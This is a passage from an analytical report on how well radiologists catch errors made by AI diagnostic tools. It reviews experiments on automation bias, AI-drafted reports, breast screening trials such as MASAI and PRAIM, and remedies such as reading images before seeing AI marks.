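Only 16% of the radiologists thought the AI was inaccurate, so open distrust did not cause this neglect. The AI was an academic system from 2019, and radiologists may weigh the output of newer tools differently.

### How bias and neglect can both be true

Suppose a radiologist working alone is right in 80 of 100 cases, and an AI is right in 90:

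| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist right on her own | 75 | 5 |
| Radiologist wrong on her own | 15 | 5 |

When the radiologist and the AI disagree, she adopts the AI's answer 40% of the time. This corrects six of her 15 mistakes in those disagreements but replaces two of her five correct answers with wrong ones. Her score rises from 80 to 84.

An experimenter who looked only at the cases where the radiologist's own reading was right and the AI was wrong would find that the AI misled her 40% of the time, and would report serious automation bias. An experimenter who looked at all 100 cases would find that she could have scored 90 by always following the AI, and would report automation neglect. Both would be correct. Trusting the AI more would reduce her neglect but increase her bias. To reduce both, she would have to get better at telling when the AI is wrong.

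The experiments differ mostly in whether they isolate the AI's mistakes. Dratsch and Pesapane measured what happened when the advice was wrong, and Taib and colleagues reported sensitivity separately for the cancers the AI had missed. Agarwal and colleagues averaged their results over an ordinary mix of good and bad advice.

The form of the AI's output probably matters too. A radiologist can simply adopt a suggested BI-RADS category, but if she sees a probability of 35%, she still has to decide what to do. The order in which she sees the images and the AI's output seems to matter less, though there is little evidence. It made almost no difference in Milan, and Agarwal and colleagues found similar accuracy across three designs with different orders.

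A study can also miss the effect of an AI's mistakes, depending on which outcome it measures. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee radiologists saw misleading estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the correct BI-RADS category, they still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. Scoring only the category would have counted those cases as successes.

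### Errors in draft reports

Much less is known about whether radiologists catch errors in AI-drafted reports. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot in which one certified radiologist and two trainees reported on 20 chest CTs, starting from either a standard template of normal findings or a simulated AI draft. The researchers used GPT-4 to write the drafts from the original reports and to insert one to three errors in half of the drafts. An experienced radiologist then checked the signed reports for clinically significant errors.

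The 30 reports that began as drafts averaged 0.27 such errors, compared with 0.38 for the 29 that began as templates. These averages come from eight and 11 errors, far too few to show whether the error rates differ. The median time fell by 24%, from 573 to 435 seconds.

Fifteen of the 30 drafts had at least one planted error, and only eight significant errors from any source remained. The readers therefore caught a good share of the planted errors, unless many of those were trivial. The researchers did not calculate a catch rate. Their software highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, which helps a reader notice a false finding but not one the draft left out. Four of the seven authors work part-time for a2z Radiology AI, which Rajpurkar co-founded.

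Aidoc has released a much larger comparison for First Read, its report-drafting software. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) covers the preliminary results from more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays. Specialist radiologists reviewed the reports without knowing which were written with First Read. On CT, they found discrepancies likely to matter clinically in 2.4% of reports with First Read and 4.4% without it. On chest X-rays, the figures were 3.3% and 4.8%.

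With this many cases, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the product's maker released the results, and the comparison depends heavily on whether the two groups of cases and radiologists were alike. In the Northwestern study, for example, radiologists chose when to use a draft.

Even if drafts caused the whole improvement, that wouldn't show that radiologists catch the AI's mistakes. Drafts can reduce errors by pointing out findings that radiologists would have missed, but they can also add errors that radiologists fail to remove, and the total combines both effects. The table shows two hypothetical ways to get from 44 discrepancies per 1,000 CT reports to 24.

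| Per 1,000 CT reports | Weak check | Strong check |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' own errors that remain | 10 | 22 |
| Errors in the drafts | 28 | 28 |
| Draft errors that radiologists catch | 14 | 26 |
| Total discrepancies | 24 | 24 |
| Total if the drafts' errors double | 38 | 26 |

Aidoc's CT result fits either column. With the weak check, half the AI's errors reach the patient, and the results look good only because the AI prevents so many human errors. If a new scanner doubled the errors in the drafts, most of the improvement would disappear under the weak check, but hardly anything would change under the strong one. To find out which column it is in, a hospital has to record the errors in the drafts as well as those in the signed reports.

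### From experiments to hospitals

The AI in these experiments was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate.

| Experiment | Readers | Images | AI wrong on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 | 40 mammograms | 30% (invented) |
| Pesapane's experiment | 6 | 200 mammograms | 30% (altered) |
| Taib and colleagues | 10 | 60 mammograms | 47% (real errors) |
| Kim and colleagues | 9 | 20 brain scans | 50% (real errors) |
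| Acosta and colleagues | 3 | 20 chest CTs | 50% of drafts (planted) |

In the Nottingham set, nearly one mammogram in four had a cancer that the AI had missed, compared with one in 833 in the earlier screening example, where such cases were almost 200 times rarer. Pesapane's team acknowledge that their results show the direction of the effect and that explanations can change it, but not how often the effect occurs in screening.

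Radiologists might well do worse in practice than in experiments. People who keep seeing an AI make mistakes learn to doubt it. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested 94 radiographers and students on bone X-rays with an AI that was wrong on nine of 21 exams. Their trust in the AI fell during the study, even though each of them judged only three exams. Radiologists whose AI is nearly always right learn to trust it instead. In the lung-clot study, radiologists rejected far fewer of the AI's flags after the first year. Rare targets are also easier to miss, whereas participants in an experiment full of cancers soon notice how common they are.

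Other differences from everyday practice suggest that the experiments underestimate how often radiologists catch the AI's mistakes. Participants have less reason to take care, because no patient suffers if they get a case wrong. The Nottingham readers had little experience of using AI, and with more they might have learned where this tool tends to fail. A radiologist at work can also look up earlier images and ask a colleague.

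Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single or limited studies, which do not establish how large or lasting the effects are. That seems fair about their size, but their direction is more certain, because wrong advice misled radiologists in Cologne and Milan, and the Nottingham readers missed more of the cancers that their AI had missed. On lasting effects, Sánchez cites a colonoscopy study in which the share of patients in whom doctors found growths without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after the doctors began using AI routinely. The study compared two periods, so something else may have changed, but if the same happens to radiologists, a catch rate measured in a tool's first month will overstate the rate in its third year.

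Earlier breast screening software gives some reason to worry. US hospitals widely adopted computer-aided detection, but Pesapane notes that later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the assumed benefit. Critics usually blame the technology of the time, though he and his colleagues suspect that radiologists' reliance on the software's marks also contributed.

Records from current practice show that radiologists still overrule AI and are usually right when they do. Iversen (2026), in *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists*, describes a review of 32,501 scans for lung clots at Northwell Health in New York. The radiologists could see the AI's result and agreed with it on 97.8% of the scans, leaving about 700 disagreements. AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* reports that the AI was right in 23% of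 these, so radiologists overruled it correctly about 550 times and wrongly about 160 times. But a clot that both the AI and the radiologist missed counts as agreement, so these figures don't measure how many of the AI's mistakes radiologists missed.

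## Whether breast screening stays accurate with fewer human readings

Breast screening programmes can count many of the cancers that both AI and radiologists miss, because cancer registries record most of them. Breast screening has also used detection software for longer than any other part of radiology, and the early results were discouraging.

### Computer-aided detection

The FDA approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) program for mammograms in 1998. Like today's detection tools, CAD marked suspicious spots on the image, but it made many more false marks. Medicare soon paid extra for it, and by 2008 US radiologists were using it on about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

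Computer-aided detection (CAD) performed poorly in everyday use. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) compared US clinics before and after they installed CAD. Specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity rose slightly, but that could have been due to chance. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) studied more than 600,000 mammograms. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and radiologists who worked both ways did significantly worse with CAD.

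A British trial had more encouraging results. In *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography* (2008), Fiona Gilbert and colleagues compared one reader using CAD with two readers working without it. The single reader found 198 of 227 cancers and the pair found 199, but the single reader recalled slightly more women (3.9% compared with 3.4%).

These results are hard to reconcile, because if CAD doesn't help a reader, one reader with CAD should find fewer cancers than two without it. Perhaps readers in the trial checked the marks more carefully than radiologists in busy clinics did. Whatever the reason, American clinics didn't get the benefit that the trial results suggested.

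### How MASAI divided the readings

The MASAI trial used modern AI much as Gilbert's trial used CAD, to let one reader do the work of two. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

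In the AI group, Transpara scored each exam from 1 to 10, as in the Córdoba trial. One radiologist read exams that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Transpara also marked suspicious areas on exams that scored 8 or more. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were supposed to turn on the marks only at the end of their own reading. They were told to recall women whose exams the program ranked in the most suspicious 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

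The researchers deliberately showed radiologists the AI's scores to make them more willing to recall women with high scores and less willing to recall those with low scores, an effect they call a "beneficial bias". But a radiologist who reads a low-scoring exam alone may overlook a cancer that the AI has scored too low, as the Nottingham readers did when the AI left a cancer unmarked.

| | Double reading | AI-supported screening |
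|---|---|---|
| Women | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Human readings | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Women recalled | 1,027 | 1,110 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 765 | 772 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Interval cancers | 93 | 82 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group than in the comparison group and found 29% more cancers (confidence interval 9% to 51%), with almost no extra false alarms.

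Radiologists often chose not to recall women whose exams the AI scored as suspicious. The AI gave 7.2% of exams its top score, but radiologists recalled only 2.1% of the women screened. Even among the 655 exams that the AI rated most suspicious, they recalled only 39%. There is no sign that radiologists became careless over the 20 months of the trial. The gain in detection was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% among all women in the trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were learning to work with the AI, though the change could be due to chance.

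### Why interval cancers are the stricter test

Finding more cancers at screening doesn't always benefit women. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Finding one of these is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to treatment the woman didn't need. The risk is highest with in situ cancers, which have not spread beyond the duct or lobule where they began, and with the lowest-grade invasive cancers.

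In MASAI, 23 of the 76 extra cancers found with AI were in situ, and 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were of the lowest grade. But the AI group had no more low-grade in situ cancers than the group screened without AI, and it had more of some aggressive types. Radiologists found fewer lobular cancers, which often look subtle on a mammogram, with AI than without it (31 compared with 40), but the difference is small enough to be chance.

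A programme could therefore raise its detection rate by finding many slow tumours while missing a few fast ones, which would appear as interval cancers. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Live Science in *'A second set of eyes'* that the interval cancer rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality". The rate is also useful for judging sign-off, because it includes cancers that a single radiologist and the AI both missed.

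*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the double-reading group. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the margin of error runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept the new method if they could rule out a rise of more than 20%, and the result narrowly met that test. If the true rate were 18% higher, AI-supported screening would cause about one extra interval cancer for every 3,000 women.

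The trial counted 11 fewer interval cancers with AI, a difference that could easily be chance, but publicity presented it as a real reduction. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announces "fewer missed cancer cases", and ecancer reports that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%. The trial did establish that radiologists could do little more than half as many readings with little or no rise in interval cancers, which is still valuable.

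Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the double-reading group, a statistically significant difference that needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus interval cancers, or 338 of 420 in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the double-reading group. Two randomly chosen groups of nearly equal size should have about the same number of cancers, but the AI group had 65 more. Chance could account for some of these. Others probably match cancers in the double-reading group that are still undetected and that the next screening round will find. The rest may be overdiagnosis.

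The size of the benefit depends on how many of the 65 were harmless tumours. If all of them were, the AI group's sensitivity for cancers that matter would be 273 out of 355, or 77%, only three percentage points better than double reading. If instead the double-reading group had 65 more undiscovered cancers, its sensitivity would be 262 out of 420, or 62%, and the AI group would be 18 points ahead. Results from the next screening round would help settle this.

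MASAI tested one AI program on one make of mammography machine, in a region with an unusually low recall rate. Eleven of the trial's 16 radiologists each read more than 5,000 screening exams a year. Programmes with less experienced readers might get different results, but Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have started using AI in screening.

### PRAIM and the exams tagged as normal

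Germany's PRAIM study was larger than MASAI and closer to everyday practice, but two radiologists still read every exam. For each exam, each radiologist chose either ordinary software or a viewer with Vara's AI. Of the 463,094 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023, 260,739 had at least one reader who used the AI.

The AI tagged the least suspicious exams as normal in the worklist. It also had what Vara calls a safety net for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these exams normal, the software reopened the case, showed her the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider.

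Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (margin of error 6% to 31%), according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The recall rate was slightly lower with AI. These detection rates are adjusted, and the raw rates were much closer, at 6.4 and 6.0. Some radiologists used the AI viewer to read exams the AI had tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left the comparison group with a disproportionate share of suspicious exams. Correcting for this was reasonable, and several alternative methods gave similar results, but the size of the benefit depends on the correction. Vara funded the study, and Vara employees helped write it.

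The safety net uses AI to catch radiologists' mistakes, instead of the reverse. Its prompt appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of these cases, recalled 541 women and found 204 cancers, 12% of all the cancers in the AI group. The researchers say radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, though the second reader might have spotted some. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 prompts that radiologists rejected pointed to a real cancer.

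The normal tags offer more direct evidence on whether radiologists read carefully when they sign off quickly. Radiologists spent 43% less time on exams with the tag, a median of 16 seconds, but healthy breasts are quicker to read anyway. A better test of care is how many cancers radiologists found in these exams with and without the AI viewer.

| Exams that the AI classified as normal | At least one reader used AI | Neither reader used AI |
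|---|---|---|
| Exams | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women recalled | 1,905 (1.2%) | 1,162 (1.1%) |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 exams | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Among exams the AI classified as normal, radiologists using it found little more than half as many cancers per exam as radiologists reading without it. A lower catch rate would produce this pattern, and few other figures from everyday screening come so close to measuring one. But there were only 45 such cancers, so chance could just about explain the gap. Radiologists who noticed something odd on a normal-tagged exam may also have moved it to their usual software, which would have shifted cancers into the comparison group. And radiologists using the AI recalled slightly more of the women with normal-tagged exams, which would be unexpected if they had stopped looking.

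The researchers also simulated leaving the normal-tagged exams unread. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group, the recall rate would have been 15.0% lower, and the programme would have needed 56.7% fewer readings. In the AI group, two radiologists read each of the 154,891 normal-tagged exams. This took about 310,000 readings, or about 15,500 for each of the 20 cancers they found, and they recalled 95 women per cancer found.

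The simulation is a good argument for autonomous reporting, but it counts only the cancers that radiologists found, so it leaves out any that both they and the AI missed. The study has not yet reported interval cancers. Those results matter even more here than in MASAI, because detection of the most common type of in situ cancer rose by 68% with AI, while the 8% rise in invasive cancers could easily be due to chance.

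### Replacing the second reader in the UK

Another way to halve the human readings is to have one radiologist read each exam and use AI as the second reader. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, using old mammograms from 50,000 women at two London screening centres. They compared the decisions of the two original readers with those of the first reader and a Google AI system.

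British programmes settle disagreements between readers through arbitration, and one of the two centres also uses it when both readers want to recall a woman. Earlier studies had mostly simulated arbitration, but Warren and colleagues had 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrate 8,732 real cases.

Sensitivity was 49.2% and specificity 96.8% with the AI, compared with 48.0% and 96.5% with two human readers. The sensitivities look low because the researchers counted every cancer that appeared within 39 months, including many that no one could have seen at the time of screening. The AI arrangement was no worse by the study's standard, which allowed a loss of up to five percentage points.

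Screening with the AI needed 46% fewer initial readings. The reduction was less than half because the AI could not process 8.7% of the exams, such as those of women with implants. But arbitrations rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. Warren and colleagues estimate that reading time would fall by 40% if an arbitration takes as long as five readings, though their counts give about 34% on that assumption. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption in a companion study of five screening services, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, and arrive at 32%.

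Arbitrators correctly overruled the AI in 2,307 of the 3,124 cases where it had flagged a woman without cancer for recall. They also overruled it for 93 women who did have cancer or developed it later. Before arbitration, either the first reader or the AI had flagged 32% of the women who later had interval cancers, compared with 15% for two human readers. After arbitration, these figures fell to 9% and 6%, so most of the AI's advantage was lost.

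Some of these decisions were reasonable. The researchers knew the exact location of the cancer in 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of those the AI had marked the wrong place. In another 24, it had marked the cancer and nothing else. Earlier mammograms, which this AI did not use, often influenced the arbitrators. A shadow that hasn't changed in three years is usually harmless, but comparing images may have falsely reassured the arbitrators about some of these women, even though knowing a patient's history is one of the main arguments for keeping a radiologist.

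The difference between the two studies shows that arbitration matters. Kelly and colleagues calculated that replacing the second reader with AI would raise detection by about 18%, before any arbitrator could reject the AI's findings. In the study by Warren and colleagues, where real arbitrators did reject AI findings, detection was 7.8 per 1,000 women with AI and 7.6 without, a difference that could be due to chance. A simulation that assumes radiologists will accept the AI's correct findings can therefore predict a benefit that patients don't receive.

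Automation bias also could not have affected the first readers, because they had made their decisions years earlier, without AI. In a live programme, a reader who knows that AI will check every exam after her might search less carefully, and this study could not detect that. Beger and colleagues call it an "independent UK trial", but it was retrospective, and several of the researchers worked for Google.

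Kelly and colleagues ran the AI on 9,266 new exams in London without affecting anyone's care. With its threshold set from mammograms taken in 2016, the AI flagged 11% of women for recall at one service and 12% at the other, compared with 4% and 5% for the first human readers. After the researchers adjusted the threshold, the AI's recall rates fell to 7% and 10%. A programme that had gone live with the original threshold would have given its radiologists a large number of cases to arbitrate and lost much of the expected time savings.

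EDITH, a large trial, should provide better evidence. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost £10 million. Recruitment has begun, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The NHS invites women for screening only every three years, so a full count of interval cancers will probably not be available before the 2030s.

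### Where one reader is the norm

In most US clinics, only one radiologist reads each mammogram. If such a clinic adopted MASAI's rule, every woman would still get one reading and those with the highest scores would get a second, which would increase the number of readings by about 7%, based on MASAI's figures.

Something similar happened in ASSURE, a study of 109 US sites in four states. *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026) compared 370,692 exams from before the sites adopted AI with 208,891 from afterwards. The AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologist. If the radiologist then decided not to recall a woman whose exam the AI rated as highly suspicious, a breast specialist reviewed the case, and the first radiologist made the final decision. Specialists reviewed 8% of exams this way, so human reading increased.

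Detection rose from 4.6 to 5.6 cancers per 1,000 exams (21.6%), and the recall rate rose from 10.6% to 11.1%. If all the extra cancers were found through the specialist reviews, it took about 80 reviews to find each one. In PRAIM, it took radiologists thousands of readings to find each cancer among exams the AI had tagged as normal. The comparison is rough because the two programmes differ in many ways, but an extra human reading seems far more likely to find a cancer in an exam the AI has flagged as suspicious.

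ASSURE compared two periods, so other changes between them may have contributed to the result. Its outcomes did not include interval cancers. Most of the researchers worked for DeepHealth, which makes the AI. In both periods, radiologists had access to older, non-AI CAD, more than a decade after Fenton and colleagues reported disappointing results for it.

South Korea also uses single reading. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in AI-STREAM, a study within the country's national programme, radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without it, with no significant change in recalls. The two single-reading studies suggest that AI helps a lone reader find more cancers, which CAD mostly failed to do, but neither shows that a lone reader can safely work faster.

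### What the studies test about sign-off

| Study | Without AI | With AI | Initial human readings | Cancers found at screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Two readers | One or two readers, depending on the score | 44% fewer (including consensus meetings) | 29% more |
| PRAIM | Two readers | Two readers, at least one using AI | No change | 18% more |
| Warren and colleagues | Two readers | One reader, with AI as the second | 46% fewer | No clear change |
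| Louis and colleagues | One reader | One reader using AI, plus a specialist review of 8% of exams | 8% more | 22% more |

Each study compares one whole way of working with another. In MASAI, for example, the AI determined how many radiologists read each exam, showed them how suspicious it was and marked the places to look. The trial can't separate the effects of these three functions. It also had no group in which a single radiologist worked without AI, so we can't tell from it how much of the second reader's contribution the AI had to replace.

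Like MASAI, the other three studies had no group without a radiologist, so none of them directly tests the effect of radiologist sign-off. The closest test is another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, which used the AI as an independent reader. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that, compared with double reading by two radiologists, one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers, and the AI as the only reader found 2% fewer. Adding a radiologist's reading to the AI's therefore raised detection by about 6%. But even when the AI was the only initial reader, radiologists met to review the exams it flagged and decide whether to recall the woman, so the comparison shows only the effect of removing the radiologist's initial reading.

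The radiologists' contribution is easiest to see when they check the AI's alarms. If every exam with the top score in MASAI had led to a recall, the AI group would have had about 3,800 recalls instead of 1,110. In London, arbitrators rejected nearly three-quarters of the AI's false recalls. The studies provide much less evidence about the radiologist's other task, finding cancers in exams that the AI rates as normal. Such cancers are rare, and newer AI probably misses fewer of them than the versions tested in these studies.

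In MASAI, double reading took 2.07 readings per woman and AI-supported screening took 1.15, apparently including consensus meetings. A radiologist who does 5,000 readings a year could therefore cover about 2,400 women under double reading and 4,300 with AI, without reading any faster. The trial didn't test whether she could also do more readings in the same hours, such as 7,000 a year, and the published results count readings, not the minutes radiologists spent on each one.

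Each radiologist's sign-off matters more when there are fewer second readings. For about nine in ten women in MASAI's AI group, no second radiologist routinely looked at the images, so a mistake by the first was less likely to be caught before the woman got her result. Judging by the interval cancer count, AI support seems to have roughly made up for this, at least with experienced readers working at the trial's pace.

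### Emergency CT and chest X-rays

Most hospital scans already get only one reading, so a hospital can't cut second readings of emergency CT or chest X-rays as MASAI did for mammograms. It has to make each reading faster or leave some images unread, and MASAI didn't test either approach.

Hospital radiologists also have a broader task. In breast screening, a radiologist decides whether a woman needs further tests for breast cancer, and the AI's score addresses that whole question. On an emergency chest CT, a radiologist looks for clots, pneumonia, fractures, tumours and much else. A low score from a clot-detection tool gives no information about tumours, so it can't justify a quicker look at the whole scan as a low breast cancer score might. Software that drafts full reports covers more findings, but no trial like MASAI has yet tested it.

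The consequences of a miss differ too. A woman with a slow-growing tumour may have it found at her next screen, while a patient sent home with an undetected brain haemorrhage may die within a week. But disease is more common among emergency patients, which may keep radiologists alert. The net effect of these differences has to be measured, and the existing hospital studies of tools for detecting haemorrhages and lung clots are less encouraging than the screening trials.

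The safety net from PRAIM and the specialist review from ASSURE would probably transfer best, because they need only one radiologist for most cases. Software could compare each signed report with the images and prompt the radiologist to reopen the case if it found a haemorrhage that the report didn't mention. In an emergency department, the prompt would have to arrive within minutes, and radiologists would soon ignore the prompts if most were false alarms. The prompts would also add work, so a hospital would have to show that they prevented enough errors to justify it.

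Hospitals would find it harder than screening programmes to learn whether such a system worked. Screening programmes know whom they screened, when each woman is due back and, through cancer registries, who developed cancer in between. Few hospitals have comparable records for missed fractures or clots, and many patients go elsewhere for their next scan. To run a trial like MASAI on chest CT, a hospital would have to define what counts as a miss for dozens of conditions, then follow every patient long enough to learn whether anything was missed.

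## What makes a radiologist's check more likely to catch errors

A hospital that can't run a trial like MASAI can still change how its radiologists use AI. Most of the proposed remedies are cheap, but few have been well tested on radiologists.

### Looking before the AI's output appears

If the software hides its marks until the radiologist has recorded an opinion, they can't influence her first search. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, Pesapane's team suggests having radiologists look first in this way, even though the order made almost no difference in the team's own experiment.

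*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the two orders on 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output with the image, and eight saw it only after giving their own answers. The table covers the cases where the AI was wrong, for findings on which experts usually agree.

| | AI shown with the image | AI shown after a first answer |
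|---|---|---|
| False AI flags that radiologists accepted | 41% | 36% |
| Findings missed by the AI that radiologists caught | 73% | 75% |

Both differences could easily be due to chance. Radiologists who answered first later revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. The AI was more accurate than they were, so they also ignored a lot of good advice, and overall accuracy was about the same in both groups (91% and 90%). The average time per image was also about the same, at roughly 190 seconds.

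Searching before seeing the software's marks made more difference in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), in which 20 students with no medical training searched mammograms for rare masses. They missed 29% of the masses when the marks appeared with the image and 21% when they searched first. The improvement came from images on which the software had marked the wrong spot. Searching first made no significant difference when the software had marked nothing, which is when a radiologist has to catch a mass the software missed.

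A radiologist who knows that the AI's marks are coming may also search less carefully before seeing them. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study in which people looked at less of the image when they expected software to check it afterwards. The FDA required US radiologists to read each mammogram without the older computer-aided detection software before turning it on, so that software's disappointing results came about under this rule, though radiologists may not always have followed it.

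Hiding the AI's marks isn't enough if the worklist shows the AI's classification. In PRAIM, radiologists could see the "normal" tag before opening an exam. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains that they could also open a list of only normal-tagged exams and read them one after another.

The dog study found no added reading time, but that result may not apply to software whose marks take longer to check. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists’ Assessment*, a review of lung nodule studies, found that reading took longer when radiologists looked at the scan before seeing the marks, and less time when they saw the marks from the start. In the two studies that compared the orders directly, looking first raised sensitivity modestly, by about two percentage points. A hospital that bought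 AI to save time would lose some of that saving by having radiologists look first.

### Setting the AI to mark more

A hospital could make the AI miss fewer cancers by lowering the score at which it marks a spot, but this would also produce more false marks. The Nottingham readers were good at dismissing false marks but poor at finding cancers the AI had missed, so Taib and colleagues concluded that hospitals should choose thresholds with AI-assisted reading in mind.

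Suppose a lower threshold raises the AI's sensitivity from 80% to 90% but doubles the share of healthy women with a false mark, from 10% to 20%. Suppose also that a radiologist accepts 95% of correct marks and finds 39% of the cancers the AI leaves unmarked, as in Nottingham. Each newly marked cancer then has a 95% chance of reaching the signed report instead of 39%. With 6 cancers per 1,000 women, the radiologist would find about one more cancer for every 3,000 women, and about 300 more healthy women would have a false mark.

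Dismissing those marks takes 75 minutes at 15 seconds each, far less of the radiologist's time than in the earlier example, where an extra minute of searching on every mammogram took about 40 hours for each additional cancer found. Most of the burden of the lower threshold falls on healthy women, because more of them are recalled. If the radiologist dismisses two-thirds of the false marks, the programme recalls 100 more women for each extra cancer, and if she dismisses nine in ten, it recalls 30 more. The benefit may also be smaller than this, because cancers that only just cross the threshold are probably subtle, and she may reject more of them.

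Not all radiologists dismiss false marks so readily. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists 90 chest X-rays with invented AI results, including four cancers labelled normal and eight healthy lungs labelled abnormal. The five radiologists in the analysis wanted a follow-up CT for 51% of those healthy patients when they read without AI, and for 86% when the AI called them abnormal. Their miss rate on the four cancers rose from 3% without AI to 33% when the AI called them normal. These readers followed the AI when it wrongly called patients abnormal as well as when it missed cancers, so more false alarms would have done real harm.

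When the AI drew a box around whatever it called abnormal, the radiologists missed the four cancers 21% of the time, rather than 33% without boxes. The boxes can't have marked those cancers, since the AI had called them normal. Bernstein and colleagues think the boxes on other images saved effort that radiologists could spend on images without boxes. But the difference is only two or three misses, and the session with boxes always came last.

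In the French double-reading study, the radiologists were more sceptical of the AI than of colleagues but still couldn't make up for its false alarms. Sossavi and colleagues report a final accuracy of 80.8% when the AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did, because the AI's threshold produced too many false alarms. A hospital that wants to lower its AI's threshold should first measure how many false alarms its radiologists dismiss.

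### Heatmaps and written reasons

An explanation should help a radiologist reject bad AI advice by showing what the advice is based on. If the AI diagnoses pneumonia but its heatmap highlights the patient's shoulder, she has a good reason to ignore the diagnosis. In Pesapane's experiment, wrong advice did roughly half as much harm when radiologists saw heatmaps, but the heatmaps always came in the last round, so the order may explain some of the difference.

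A larger experiment, led by Sarah Jabbour at the University of Michigan and published in 2023, was less encouraging. Hospital clinicians in 13 US states judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's breathing failure, using the chest X-ray and clinical details. Each clinician saw advice from a standard AI model on some patients, and on others from a model that the researchers had made systematically biased. The researchers decided at random which clinicians also saw explanations. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the results:

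| | Advice alone | Advice with an image-based explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% correct | 77.4% correct |
| Biased model | 61.7% correct | 63.9% correct |

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The biased model lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and the explanations recovered only two of these, which could be chance. Two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be biased by a patient's demographics. Breast radiologists reading mammograms may be better than general hospital staff at recognising a heatmap that makes no sense, which might explain some of the difference from Pesapane's result.

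Chatbots can give their reasons in sentences, which may be more persuasive than a coloured overlay. In a study from Seoul National University Hospital, published in August 2026, ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases with suggestions from OpenAI models. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that better written reasons made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept a wrong one (odds ratio 1.71). In one case, the model mistook a benign-sounding type of chest tumour for a synovial sarcoma, and four of the five readers agreed with its well-argued explanation.

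Whether well-argued suggestions help overall depends on how often the model is right. Suppose readers reject 30% of correct suggestions and accept 30% of wrong ones when the suggestions are poorly argued. Given the odds ratios from Seoul, better arguments would lower the first figure to about 25% and raise the second to about 42%.

| Share of suggestions that are correct | Extra correct ones accepted, per 100 | Extra wrong ones accepted, per 100 |
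|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| 76% | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| 27% | 1.3 | 9.0 |

In the study, GPT-5 was 76% accurate when working from descriptions written by radiologists, while the older GPT-4o was 27% accurate when working from the images. Persuasive reasons clearly help only when the model is rarely wrong, so they are a poor safeguard against its mistakes. Readers with more expertise accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

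Explanations also take time to read, and they help least when the AI misses a finding. A heatmap can show why the AI marked a spot, but if the AI overlooked a nodule, the heatmap may not draw attention to it.

### Training

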